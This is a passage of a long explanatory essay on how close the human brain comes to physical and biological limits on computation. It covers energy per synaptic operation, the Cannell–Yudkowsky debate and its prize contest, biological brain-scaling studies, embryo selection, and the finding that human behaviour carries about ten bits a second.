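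Neurons fire rarely. According to Quanta Magazine, they average about four spikes a second, although they could fire 500 times a second, and a synapse transmits only about one spike in five. Each synapse therefore averages 0.8 transmissions a second. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (Karbowski, 2012) estimates firing rates from glucose consumption in several mammals, and finds averages of about one spike a second, with a range of 0 to 2.3.

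This apparent waste suits an organ that is short of energy. A neuron would send the most information by firing about 250 times a second, but it sends the most per unit of energy by firing fewer than 10 times a second. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes an earlier experiment on the synapse that relays signals from the retina to the thalamus. Larger currents would have carried more information, but currents of the natural size carried the most per unit of energy. Evolution therefore seems to have tuned at least some synapses for energy efficiency. But tuning only finds the best setting for a given mechanism, and a different mechanism might be far more efficient.

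Estimates of the number of synapses in the brain usually range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. In 2012, Karbowski used figures of roughly 10 to 100 distinguishable strengths per synapse, which is 3.3 to 6.6 bits. *Brain Efficiency* cites measurements in the hippocampus that average about 5 bits per synapse.

### Energy per synaptic operation

A synaptic operation is what one synapse does when one spike arrives. If 10¹⁴ synapses each receive one spike a second, a 10-watt brain uses 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or about 620,000 electronvolts. (An electronvolt, or eV, is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.) This figure includes each operation's share of the energy used for wiring and upkeep.

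Karbowski's 2012 study provides a check. He divided the glucose that brain tissue consumes by the number of synapses in it, and found that a synapse in the primate cortex uses 5,000 to 9,000 glucose molecules a second. Burning one molecule releases about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, so the middle of the range is about 200,000 eV a second. At one spike a second, that is about a third of the 620,000 eV above.

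The choice of task matters much more. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 0.0185 eV, but a synapse presumably does more than erase one bit. If its job is to multiply the incoming signal by a stored strength, the minimum energy depends on how precise the multiplication must be and whether it is digital or analogue.

| What one synaptic operation has to achieve | Least energy (eV) | How far the brain's 620,000 eV is above it |
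|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit | 0.0185 | 7.5 orders of magnitude |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally, erasing only the inputs (DaemonicSigil) | 0.32 | 6.3 |
| The same with 120 to 12,000 erasures, as in circuits like today's | 2.2 to 220 | 5.4 to 3.4 |
| Multiply with noisy analogue signals to 5 bits | about 100 | 3.8 |
| Multiply with noisy analogue signals to 8 bits (Cannell) | about 6,000 | 2.0 |

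For the same brain, with the same power and number of spikes, energy use is anywhere from 100 to 30 million times the minimum, depending on which operation is counted. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million (5.7 orders of magnitude) falls within this range, but he didn't say which operation he meant.

Estimates based on the information a synapse actually passes on differ again. Karbowski (2024) estimates that sending one bit through a synapse takes about 10⁵ kT of energy, which is 5.2 orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit, and that storing one bit through learning takes about 5 × 10⁶ kT, which is 6.9 orders of magnitude above it.

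The brain's 10⁻¹³ joules per operation is also what Forethought's chip used for one 8-bit FLOP. On this count the two are level, but a chip has to bring its numbers from memory first. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that reading 10¹⁵ bits of stored connection strengths from memory 3 centimetres away would take about 3,000 joules. Doing so a hundred times a second would draw 300 kilowatts. A brain avoids this cost because each synapse stores the strength that it uses, and only the neurons' outputs have to travel. (AI companies reduce the cost by processing many inputs each time they fetch the numbers.)

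### Two physicists and a FLOP estimate

In 2020, two physicists thought it very unlikely that the brain runs close to the Landauer limit, which allows about 10²² bit erasures per second on 20 watts. They were advising Joseph Carlsmith, an Open Philanthropy analyst who was estimating how much computation it would take to match a brain.

Jess Riedel of NTT Research accepted this as an upper bound but expected the real number to be much lower, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). Most of what happens in a brain, such as cell maintenance, produces heat without computing anything. He also pointed to nerves whose messages are well understood, such as those that carry the signal to kick a leg. That signal contains very few bits, and the nerves use far more energy than those bits require. Some biological systems move billions of molecules to communicate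 about 5 bits.

Jared Kaplan, then a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University, thought the real figure was "almost certainly many orders of magnitude" below the bound. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), he compares the exercise to using the world's population as an upper bound on fraudulent votes in an American election. He expected most of the brain's computation to be visible as signals passing between synapses. To get near 10²², each neuron would have to do a vast amount of hidden computation, which he found implausible because neurons are much alike across species, including simple animals with very few of them. He added that any system that makes its signals large enough to rise above noise must waste heat, and that almost everything in the brain seems to work this way.

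Cannell published two years later, so neither was replying to him. He would agree with much of this, since his minimum for a synaptic operation is about 300,000 times the energy of one erasure. Unlike them, he considers most of that factor unavoidable for a machine of this kind.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do everything a brain can, given the right software. He found a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, based on modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, which is about what one H100 chip does, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He warned that memory and the speed of moving data might matter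 as much, and that the software might be very hard to create.

Dividing Carlsmith's range by the brain's 20 watts gives between 5 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Forethought's ceiling for irreversible computers, 3 × 10¹⁹, is 3.8 to 7.8 orders of magnitude higher. But Carlsmith was estimating how much computation is enough to match the brain, and he says that none of his methods directly gives the minimum. If a program could do the brain's work with a hundredth of the FLOP, the brain would be a hundred times less efficient than this comparison assumes, and the gap would be two orders of magnitude larger.

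### How Cannell gets to two orders of magnitude

*Brain Efficiency* builds its minimum from four arguments.

1. *A reliable bit takes about 1 eV.* Cannell regards the usual Landauer limit as a minimum for bits too noisy to be useful. On his figures, a bit with an energy of 0.02 eV comes out wrong 49 per cent of the time, and one with 0.1 eV about 1 per cent of the time. At about 1 eV, a graphics chip made of the smallest possible transistors would make roughly two errors a month.
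2. *A wire pays for the bit again at every nanometre.* Cannell models a wire as a row of "tiles" about a nanometre long. Each is a tiny device that passes the bit to the next and dissipates 0.1 to 1 eV. This comes to roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which matches the wires in real chips. For all the brain's axons and dendrites, at about 10 bits per second, it gives 0.1 to 1 watt.
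3. *A precise analogue signal needs many particles.* If a signal consists of N electrons or ions, random variation in their number grows with the square root of N. Telling 256 levels apart, which is 8-bit precision, therefore takes about 256² particles, or 65,536. At 0.1 eV each, one multiplication costs about 6,000 eV, and 10¹⁴ of them a second cost about 0.1 watts.
4. *Heat prevents a large reduction in size.* A smaller brain would have shorter wires, but the same power would have to escape through a smaller surface. Cannell calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, cooled only by its own radiation, would reach about 1,180 kelvin.

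His minimum for wiring and synapses together is between 0.2 and 2 watts, compared with about 10 watts in a real brain. He concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for its size, but says it may be a few orders of magnitude from the limit for a brain of any size.

Cannell's minimum for the synapses, 0.1 watts, equals Levy and Calvert's estimate of the power the cortex spends on computation. Yet he concludes that the brain is nearly optimal, while they conclude that its computation falls short of the ideal by a factor of 10⁸. They count a few bits of output per second for each neuron, whereas Cannell counts a separate 8-bit multiplication at each of a neuron's thousands of synapses for every spike. Measuring the brain's energy use cannot settle which description of its work is right.

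The size of the gap also depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits, because each extra bit of precision quadruples the minimum energy. Cannell defends the choice by noting that artificial networks need about 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well. He accepts that most synapses are less precise, but argues that the most precise ones account for most of the average energy. At 5 bits, the average he cites for the hippocampus, the minimum falls to about 100 eV and the gap grows from 2 to 3.8 orders of magnitude. A synapse that does not respond to four spikes out of five can also hardly deliver a precise 8-bit product for each spike. It could do so on average over many spikes, but then each spike accounts for less than one such multiplication.

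The heat argument is weaker still. Blood carries heat out of a brain and a heatsink draws it out of a chip, so neither relies on radiation to stay cool. When a commenter objected, Cannell said that he had meant the temperature without such cooling, and that this part was not central to his case. Engineers can cool a machine far better than blood cools a brain, so the limit on a skull's size is weak evidence about the limit on a machine's.

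### Whether a computer has to lose the energy in a bit

DaemonicSigil's reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, accepts that representing a bit reliably takes more energy, but denies that a computer has to turn this energy into heat. Cannell had cited a paper by Michael Frank, now at Vaire. DaemonicSigil points out that Frank assumes only at first that a bit's whole energy is lost, then explains that a machine could recover part of it. Physics requires the loss of only kT ln 2, even for a very reliable bit.

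The glass-bead experiment supports DaemonicSigil's argument. Erasure released, on average, less than a tenth of the energy in the barrier that held the bead in place, but it had to be very slow and sometimes failed.

Cannell replied that every conventional computer does lose the whole energy of the bit, as does the brain. He added that Frank was only one of his sources, and that another had derived a minimum of about 1 eV for a practical bit. His reply describes existing machines fairly, but it makes the 1 eV a property of a type of computer, while the original claim was about thermodynamics.

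DaemonicSigil also asks why the multiplication has to be analogue. If a digital circuit can do the same job, it only needs to erase two 8-bit inputs at about 0.02 eV per bit, a total of 0.32 eV. Cannell called this "nonsense", saying it ignores how real multipliers work and the wires inside them.

Cannell has a point about the wires and gates, but they don't account for the brain's energy use. Even 12,000 erasures, the most in the table above, would take only about 220 eV at the Landauer limit, and the brain uses nearly 3,000 times as much. The digital multiplier needs about as much energy as his analogue one only if each erasure also takes his full 1 eV, which brings the digital total to between 120 and 12,000 eV. The disagreement about multiplication therefore depends on the disagreement about recovering a bit's energy.

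### The physics of wires

Since communication takes most of the cortex's signalling energy, Cannell's case depends more on wires than on synapses. DaemonicSigil objects that moving a bit requires no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can in principle recover the energy that set it moving. Cannell had already conceded that light and superconductors can carry signals with almost no loss. But he considers light too bulky for the short wires that fill a chip, because its wavelength is about a thousand times the size of his tiles. He also considers superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future. DaemonicSigil answers that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

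Steven Byrnes rejected the tile model even for ordinary metal wires. He argued that a wire's electrical behaviour depends only on its resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit of length, and not on the quantum wavelength of its electrons, from which Cannell took the size of a tile. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* quotes his example of a circuit that raises the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal travels at a large fraction of the speed of light and crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together.

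In Cannell's picture, each tile copies its bit from the one before, which erases the tile's old bit and so must release heat. But in Byrnes's wire, neighbouring stretches never hold different values, so the signal erases nothing on its way and the Landauer limit doesn't apply. Neither persuaded the other. Cannell maintained that a signal picks up noise at each nanoscale step and, at the smallest bit energies, decays exponentially. Byrnes said he would stay sceptical until someone derived this from the standard formulas for electrical noise.

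Cannell's best evidence for the tiles is that they predict the energy real wires use, but standard circuit theory predicts it too. A chip's wires have a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre. Charging and draining that capacitance at 0.7 volts uses CV², or about 100 femtojoules per millimetre, the same as Cannell's upper figure. The two predictions differ at lower voltages, and at 0.1 volts Cannell's rule gives 10 femtojoules per millimetre while the capacitance formula gives 2. In both cases, the energy used depends on how engineers build and drive the wire.

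The commenter spxtr then worked through a cable that would break Cannell's bound. LDF5-50A is a rigid coaxial cable, a conductor inside a metal tube, and its signal weakens by 10.9 decibels over 100 metres at 5 gigahertz:

1. Put in 1 watt of signal. About 94 milliwatts come out at the far end, and the other 906 turn into heat. (The stated loss would leave 81 milliwatts, which barely alters the result.)
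2. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most information that a noisy channel can carry: the bandwidth multiplied by log₂(1 + S/N), where S is the received signal power and N the noise power.
3. With a bandwidth of 5 gigahertz and only thermal noise at 100 °C, this is about 160 billion bits per second.
4. Dividing the heat by the number of bits and by the length gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

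That is nearly 200 times below Cannell's lower figure of 10 femtojoules. Much more noise would raise it only slightly, to about 0.07 femtojoules. Spxtr concluded that chip wires use 10 to 100 femtojoules because of many engineering constraints, not a theoretical minimum.

Cannell later said he had been wrong to model the coaxial cable as a chain of relays, but that such cables are enormous, do little better than his figure in practice, and have no bearing on nanoscale wires. He may be right about chips, since no such cable could fit inside one. But the tile model was supposed to apply to electronic wires in general, so a single wire that beats it shows that it isn't a law.

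### Ions and photons

Yudkowsky's own objection was simpler and rested on how many particles the brain moves to send one signal. A neuron has to pump thousands of ions for each spike, and each synapse releases thousands of neurotransmitter molecules that the cell has to collect afterwards. Each of these steps is irreversible and dissipates at least the Landauer minimum. An optical fibre could carry the signal much faster with one or two photons. He couldn't see how the brain could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit.

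Cannell replied that the particles provide precision. Representing an analogue number to 8 bits of accuracy takes tens of thousands of ions, electrons or photons. A synapse also stores its strength, adjusts it through learning and amplifies the signal. A 1 eV photon has a wavelength of more than a micrometre, larger than the smallest synapses, so light is better suited to long-distance links than to the brain's crowded wiring. Yudkowsky answered that counting tens of thousands of particles to represent a number is itself a wasteful design, because eight digital bits can represent the same 256 levels.

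Yudkowsky is right about the physical limit, because thermodynamics doesn't require a mind to use analogue signals. Cannell's point about the size of photons matters for building a replacement brain in the same volume, but not for a data centre, which can be larger.

### The 2023 prize contest

The dispute led to a small contest, with prizes for new and substantial technical arguments about Cannell's claims. The organiser judged the entries and excluded general arguments about whether AI would take off suddenly or kill everyone. The contest drew more than a hundred comments. Cannell, Eli Tyre and the organiser all contributed to the prize money.

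Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Steven Byrnes each won $150. Erdil, who later that year co-wrote the Epoch study of CMOS, won for pressing both sides to state exactly where they disagreed. He had also been the first to suggest testing the wire bound on a real cable. DaemonicSigil won for a further post with detailed calculations of the time and energy needed to erase a bit, and Byrnes won for arguing patiently about wires. The organiser also singled out four of spxtr's comments.

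The organiser had once been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, but the contest left him "much more skeptical". He judged the tile model "likely invalid" and said its claims needed more explicit detail and peer review, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He said he was judging as a layman, so his change of mind is weak evidence about the physics. The coaxial calculation is much better evidence because anyone can check it.

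### Conventional hardware

These objections refute the claim that the brain is close to a fundamental limit on computation. When a commenter complained that Cannell kept shortening a claim about ordinary computers into one about all computation, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", meaning irreversible machines of the kind people know how to build.

The narrower claim has some independent support. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the best efficiency CMOS chips could reach is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP per joule, or 5,300 eV per operation. Cannell's minimum for an analogue multiplication is close to this, at about 6,000 eV, although it is derived from noise in analogue signals rather than from transistors and chip wires. By the CMOS estimate, a brain operation of 620,000 eV takes about 120 times the energy that conventional silicon might eventually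 need, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 20 to 560 times.

This agreement still depends on treating a synaptic operation as an 8-bit multiplication. If 4 bits are enough, the central estimate rises to 470 times. The CMOS estimate is also uncertain because it omits memory and analogue circuits, which would shift it in opposite directions. A reasonable estimate of the headroom for conventional hardware is one to three orders of magnitude, though both ends of that range are quite uncertain.

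Cannell thinks this is enough to rule out a sudden takeoff by an AI that rewrites its own code on ordinary chips. He compares his task to checking whether a planned nuclear test will set fire to the atmosphere, which doesn't require showing that no future technology could. Another commenter replied that rewriting code doesn't change how much energy a chip uses per operation, so a limit on that energy can't stop it. Cannell answered that the improvement has to come from somewhere, and that Yudkowsky had cited the brain's thermodynamic inefficiency as one source. Ruling out that source still leaves improvement through software.

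### Efficient synapses and efficient thinking

A commenter on the contest's results objected to comparing a chip's FLOP per second with a brain's synaptic operations. FLOP per second counts the sums or products a chip gives its user each second, while a count of synaptic operations describes activity inside the brain and doesn't translate into any particular performance. Even if every synapse were as efficient as physics allows, and necessary to the way the brain does a task, there might still be a far more efficient way to do that task.

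Arithmetic is an extreme example. The commenter estimated that a person would do fewer than 0.008 multiplications of two decimal numbers a second. At the brain's 20 watts, each multiplication takes at least 2,500 joules. An H100 does about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations with the same energy. Even if only the extra watt that hard thinking takes is counted, the chip is more than 14 orders of magnitude more energy-efficient at this task, although the brain and the chip use similar amounts of energy for each of their own basic operations.

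People multiply decimals inefficiently because their method has to recruit an enormous number of synapses to carry a single digit. Someone who learns a quicker method uses less energy per answer, even though their synapses work exactly as before. Brains also did not evolve to multiply decimals, and the comparison would look very different for walking across a crowded room.

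## Biological studies: how far a brain made of neurons could be improved

Biologists have asked how much better a brain could get while still being made of neurons. Their estimates are far smaller than those based on physical limits. The best size for a human brain may be two or three times its present size, and a brain that size might have about one and a half times the processing power.

### Longer wires and noisy axons

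Adding neurons is the obvious way to improve a brain, but each one needs connections. If every unit in a network has its own line to every other unit, U units need U(U − 1) lines, so doubling the units roughly quadruples the number of lines. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) explains that real brains avoid this by grouping neurons into modules and connecting each module to only some of the others. Each module in the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, so a signal can get from one module to another in about two steps on average.

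Long-distance wiring still grows faster than the rest of the brain. On Hofman's figures for monkeys, apes and humans, doubling a brain's volume roughly doubles its grey matter (cell bodies, synapses and local wiring) but multiplies its white matter (long-distance wiring) by about 2.4. In *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, which compares primates over a 350-fold range of brain sizes, white matter takes up about a third of the cerebrum in the smaller species and 48 per cent in humans. Despite this extra wiring, larger brains are less well connected, especially over long distances.

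Longer wires also mean longer delays. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry neurons' output, conduct faster. But doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and speeds up its pulses by only about 40 per cent, according to Douglas Fox's 2011 *Scientific American* article *The Limits of Intelligence*. Larger brains have thicker axons, but not thick enough to keep the delays constant. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* argues that brains keep long-distance fibres apart from local circuits because this layout minimises delays.

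Evolution could instead shrink the neurons and pack them closer together, but then noise becomes a problem. Neurons produce their pulses with ion channels, tiny protein valves that thermal vibration can open or close by accident. Stiffer channels would do this less often but take more energy to operate. Neurons use many loose channels, so one error rarely matters, but a very thin axon doesn't have room for enough of them. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calculated with colleagues that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because a single channel opening by accident can set off a pulse. The brain's thinnest axons probably already fire about six accidental pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would fire more than 100.

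Making neurons fire more often wouldn't help much either. Hofman cites an estimate that the energy supply limits axons to about seven pulses a second on average, and neurons in the cortex already typically fire a few times a second.

Laughlin expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit on what brains can do. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist in Bremen, points out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals use the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, even though their brains look nothing alike. *The Limits of Intelligence* takes this as a sign that the design is mature and has little room left for improvement. It may be the best way to wire neurons together, but other components might work better than neurons, and none has had a chance to evolve for half a billion years.

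### The best size for a human brain

Hofman extrapolated the growth of the primate brain to sizes that no primate has reached. In his model, the cortex and its wiring take up a growing share of the brain as it enlarges. The rest, including the cerebellum and brain stem, also grows at first, peaking at 366 cubic centimetres when the whole brain is about 3,500 cubic centimetres, and then shrinks. At about 8,750 cubic centimetres, the cortex and its wiring would leave no room for anything else. Hofman takes 3,500 cubic centimetres as the size with the greatest processing power and estimates that modern human brains, at about 1,400, have two-thirds of that power. A brain of the best size would therefore be 2.5 times as large as ours and 1.5 times as powerful.

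Hofman also describes two models based on different constraints. John Prothero and John Sundsten calculated that the total area of the openings through which fibres leave the folds of the cortex is greatest in a brain of 2,800 cubic centimetres. Peter Cochrane and colleagues modelled the trade-off between the number of connections and the speed of conduction, and found that the human brain is 20 to 30 per cent below the optimum, which it would reach at about twice its present volume. They didn't expect heat or energy supply to limit its size until it was at least ten times larger.

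Cochrane's figures allow for an improvement of 25 to 43 per cent, and Hofman's for 50 per cent. Both estimates are between 0.1 and 0.2 orders of magnitude.

The agreement on size is encouraging, but none of these models measures thinking. Hofman uses the volume of the brain outside the cortex as his index of processing power, which is odd because he gives the cortex the key role in intelligence. The models also change only the scale of the present design. Hofman accepts that new structures or more specialised areas could evolve, though he sees no path of gradual improvement within the existing body plan.

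### Primates, elephants and whales

A cow's brain is more than 100 times larger than a mouse's, but cows are no cleverer than mice. One reason is that in most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons. Jon Kaas and his colleagues found that this happens much less in primates. An owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of a marmoset's and roughly twice as many neurons. In rodents, doubling the brain's mass adds only 60 per cent more neurons. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

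Human brains follow the primate rule, which supports Cannell's description of them as scaled-up primate brains. But they have also changed in ways that scaling alone doesn't predict. According to Hofman, people have more white matter under the prefrontal cortex than other primates do, even allowing for size, and some columns of neurons there are wider.

*Brain Efficiency* also gives neuron counts for elephants and whales. People have about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex and 80 billion in the whole brain. Elephants have about 250 billion in total, but only about 6 billion in the neocortex. Long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion in the neocortex, nearly twice as many as people. So the number of cortical neurons can't by itself explain why people developed advanced technology and whales didn't. Roth thinks that intelligence across species depends on both the number of cortical neurons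 and the speed at which they communicate, and whales' neurons communicate slowly because they are spread out. Whales also have no hands and, as far as anyone knows, no language.

The comparison with chimpanzees makes Hofman's limit look less restrictive. A human brain weighs about 1,350 grams, 3.2 times as much as a chimpanzee's, which weighs about 420. Hofman's best brain would be 2.5 times as large as ours. If extra neurons account for most of the mental difference between chimpanzees and people, a similar increase could matter enormously, even though it is less than half an order of magnitude. If language accounts for most of the difference, as Cannell believes, the extra neurons might add little. We can't tell from anatomy which explanation is right, because people have both more neurons than chimpanzees and language.

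### Differences between people

Comparing people removes some of these complications, since nearly everyone has language. In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) compared brain scans and test scores for 13,608 British adults. After they allowed for sex, age, height and social background, the correlation between brain volume and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) was 0.19. This means that less than 4 per cent (0.19 squared) of the variation in scores was associated with differences in brain volume.

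This correlation allows a rough guess about the double-sized brain in Cochrane's model. If the standard deviation of brain volume is about a tenth of the average, a brain twice the average size is 10 standard deviations above it. With a correlation of 0.19, the predicted score is 1.9 standard deviations above average, or about 28 IQ points. But nobody has a brain that large, and the correlation may not be entirely due to volume causing higher scores.

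Wiring also seems to matter. *The Limits of Intelligence* describes a 2009 study by Martijn van den Heuvel in which people with more direct paths between brain areas had higher IQs. In the same year, Edward Bullmore and colleagues tested 29 people and found the best working memory in those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas. The sample was small, but the result fits the trade-offs above. Direct long-distance connections use a lot of resources, and brains with fewer of them seem to do worse.

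A gain of 28 IQ points would move an average person into roughly the top 3 per cent. Since IQ only ranks people, we can't infer from this whether such a person would do research 10 per cent faster or ten times faster. Scores above about 195 also have no meaning as rankings, because only eight billion people are alive to be ranked.

### Embryo selection

Genetic enhancement could take biological brains beyond the present human range. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) estimated how much parents could raise their child's IQ by choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

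| Selection | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | under 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | under 130 |

Selecting the best of 1,000 embryos instead of the best of 10 only doubles the gain, because very high scores are rare. Repeating the selection produces a larger gain, but it would require turning stem cells from each chosen embryo into eggs and sperm, so that many generations could pass in the laboratory without anyone growing up in between.

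The figures depend on how well genes predict IQ. If a predictor explains a fraction r² of the variance in a trait with standard deviation σ, its predictions for embryos of the same parents have a standard deviation of about σ√(r²/2), because about half the genetic variance in a population is within families. Shulman and Bostrom used 7.5 points for this spread, which corresponds to a predictor that explains half the variance in IQ if σ is 15.

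Real predictors were far worse. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that the technology of the time would give an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. The formula gives a similar result. If a predictor explains 5 per cent of the differences in IQ, its scores have a spread of 2.4 points within a family, and the best of five embryos would be about 2.8 points above average. Karavani and colleagues also tested the method on height in large families with grown-up children. In most of these families, the child with the highest genetic score was not the tallest.

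Better predictors will raise the gain, but only by the square root of the improvement. A predictor ten times as good, at 50 per cent, would roughly triple the gain.

### Adding up ten thousand genes

Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded a company that screens embryos, extrapolated much further in a 2014 essay, *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*. He argued that a person with the favourable version of every relevant gene might be about 100 standard deviations above average, or more than 1,000 IQ points. He also warned that IQ scores may have no meaning in that range.

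Hsu's figure comes from the additive model, in which each genetic variant adds or subtracts a fixed amount whatever other variants a person carries. Hsu estimated that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence. Having all the good ones is like tossing 10,000 coins and getting heads every time. The average number of heads is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, so 10,000 heads would be 100 standard deviations above average. Nobody comes close to having all the good variants, because so many favorable outcomes are very unlikely to occur together by chance.

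The additive model predicts differences between ordinary people fairly well, but everyone in the data has a mixture of favourable and unfavourable variants, so this is weak evidence about people with extreme combinations. Two variants that each help an average brain might do the same job, so having both would add little. Others might help only until the brain reaches a different limit, such as the delays and accidental pulses described above.

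Height is a useful check, because the additive model works well for it too and it also involves thousands of variants. The standard deviation of height is about 7 centimetres, so a gain of 100 standard deviations would make a person about 7 metres taller than average, and a human body that size couldn't stand up. Hsu's best counterargument is that breeders have moved some traits in crops and livestock many standard deviations beyond the original range. But they did it over many generations and could discard the failures at each step, so their success makes the ten-generation estimate more believable than the 1,000-point one.

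### Ten bits a second

Hofman and Hsu both assume that a better brain would be a larger or better-built version of the present one. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) suggests that people may be limited by something else. It found that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion.

The information in an action depends on how many alternatives there were and how likely each was. For a typist, Zheng and Meister calculate the rate like this:

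1. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, which is about 10 characters a second.
2. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit.
3. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second.

How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it makes no difference to the text. Without a task that determines which differences matter, the rate would depend on how finely somebody measured the movements.

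Slow fingers don't explain the result. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, with hardly any movement, and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. (The paper gives 10¹⁶, but its figure of 65 bits is right.) One recent record-setter studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second.

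The figure of ten bits a second should be read as an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits a second, for pressing the right key when a light comes on, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) put the capacity of cognitive control, the process that selects what reaches consciousness, at only 3 to 4 bits a second. The figure for the senses also depends on where it is measured. The 6 million cone cells in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, but the optic nerve carries at most about 100 million. Even if only the optic nerve's output is counted, the brain discards all but about one bit in ten million.

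Critics object mainly that the measurement leaves out unconscious processing. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but expects much higher rates for unconscious processes such as walking, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), he and Andrew Pruszynski argue in a published comment that unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

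Zheng and Meister do consider unconscious processing, but mainly as a way of learning. Kittens raised among vertical stripes develop reorganised visual circuits, but they have learned only about 2 bits of information about the range of angles in their world. This is a good argument against the idea that vast amounts of unnoticed detail enter memory, but it doesn't answer Sauerbrei's point, which is about movements made from moment to moment.

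Zheng and Meister conclude from this low rate that the brain has about 10,000 times more storage than it needs. With 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each, it could hold about 50 terabytes. Someone who took in 10 bits a second without sleeping for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, and the genome adds less than one. Cannell had used nearly the same figure for synapses to argue the opposite. He found that it closely matched everything the senses take in over a lifetime, after compression, and wrote that this was "probably not a coincidence". Counting synapses won't resolve their disagreement, which is about how much of that input a brain has to keep.

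### Whether the bottleneck could be removed

A person can follow only one conversation at a party, and a chess grandmaster considers moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, at 10 bits a second each, the gap in information rate between the senses and behaviour would be much smaller. This would raise the total rate of thought 1,000-fold, far more than any of the estimates from brain size.

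Nobody knows what prevents it. *Vision* (2025) attributes the bottleneck in sight to the energy that neural computation uses. But circuits for seeing and deciding don't seem to need much of the brain. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that makes simple decisions much as monkeys do, and hundreds of these would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, had 650,000 units, equivalent to the neurons in a few square millimetres of cortex. A thousand copies would take up about 2 per cent of the human cortex. These tasks are much simpler than a train of thought, but the small size of the circuits makes a general shortage of neurons or energy an unlikely explanation.

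Zheng and Meister suggest that the restriction is inherited from early nervous systems, which steered animals towards food. An animal can only be in one place and move in one direction at a time. If thinking reuses that machinery, a mind with another origin might not have the restriction. They also suggest that the billions of neurons in the prefrontal cortex may be used for switching between the thousands of small tasks that fill a day. If so, running several trains of thought at once could take many more neurons than the simple circuits imply.

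A faster connection to a computer probably wouldn't remove the limit. Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, would communicate through one at about 10 bits a second, which a telephone already allows. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious, because all the measurements come from people using their own bodies and so can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain. Jiang still expects diminishing returns. Brain rhythms have kept almost the same timing across mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume, perhaps because muscles work at similar speeds in all of them. A stream of plans running orders of magnitude faster than the body would need timing that no brain has evolved to handle.

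Removing the bottleneck might also improve intelligence less than one would expect from the numbers. The rate measures how many choices a person makes, but it is a very poor measure of how good those choices are or how much computation went into them. A chess position typically offers about 30 legal moves, so choosing one takes at most about 5 bits for both a beginner and a grandmaster, even though the grandmaster chooses better moves.

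### The same limits in other materials

Most of the limits in this section apply to neurons rather than to thinking machines in general. Chips have a noise problem too. *The Limits of Intelligence* forecast that transistors would become unpredictable at about 10 nanometres, when a single stray atom could change how they behave. But engineers, unlike evolution, can change materials and start again with a new design.

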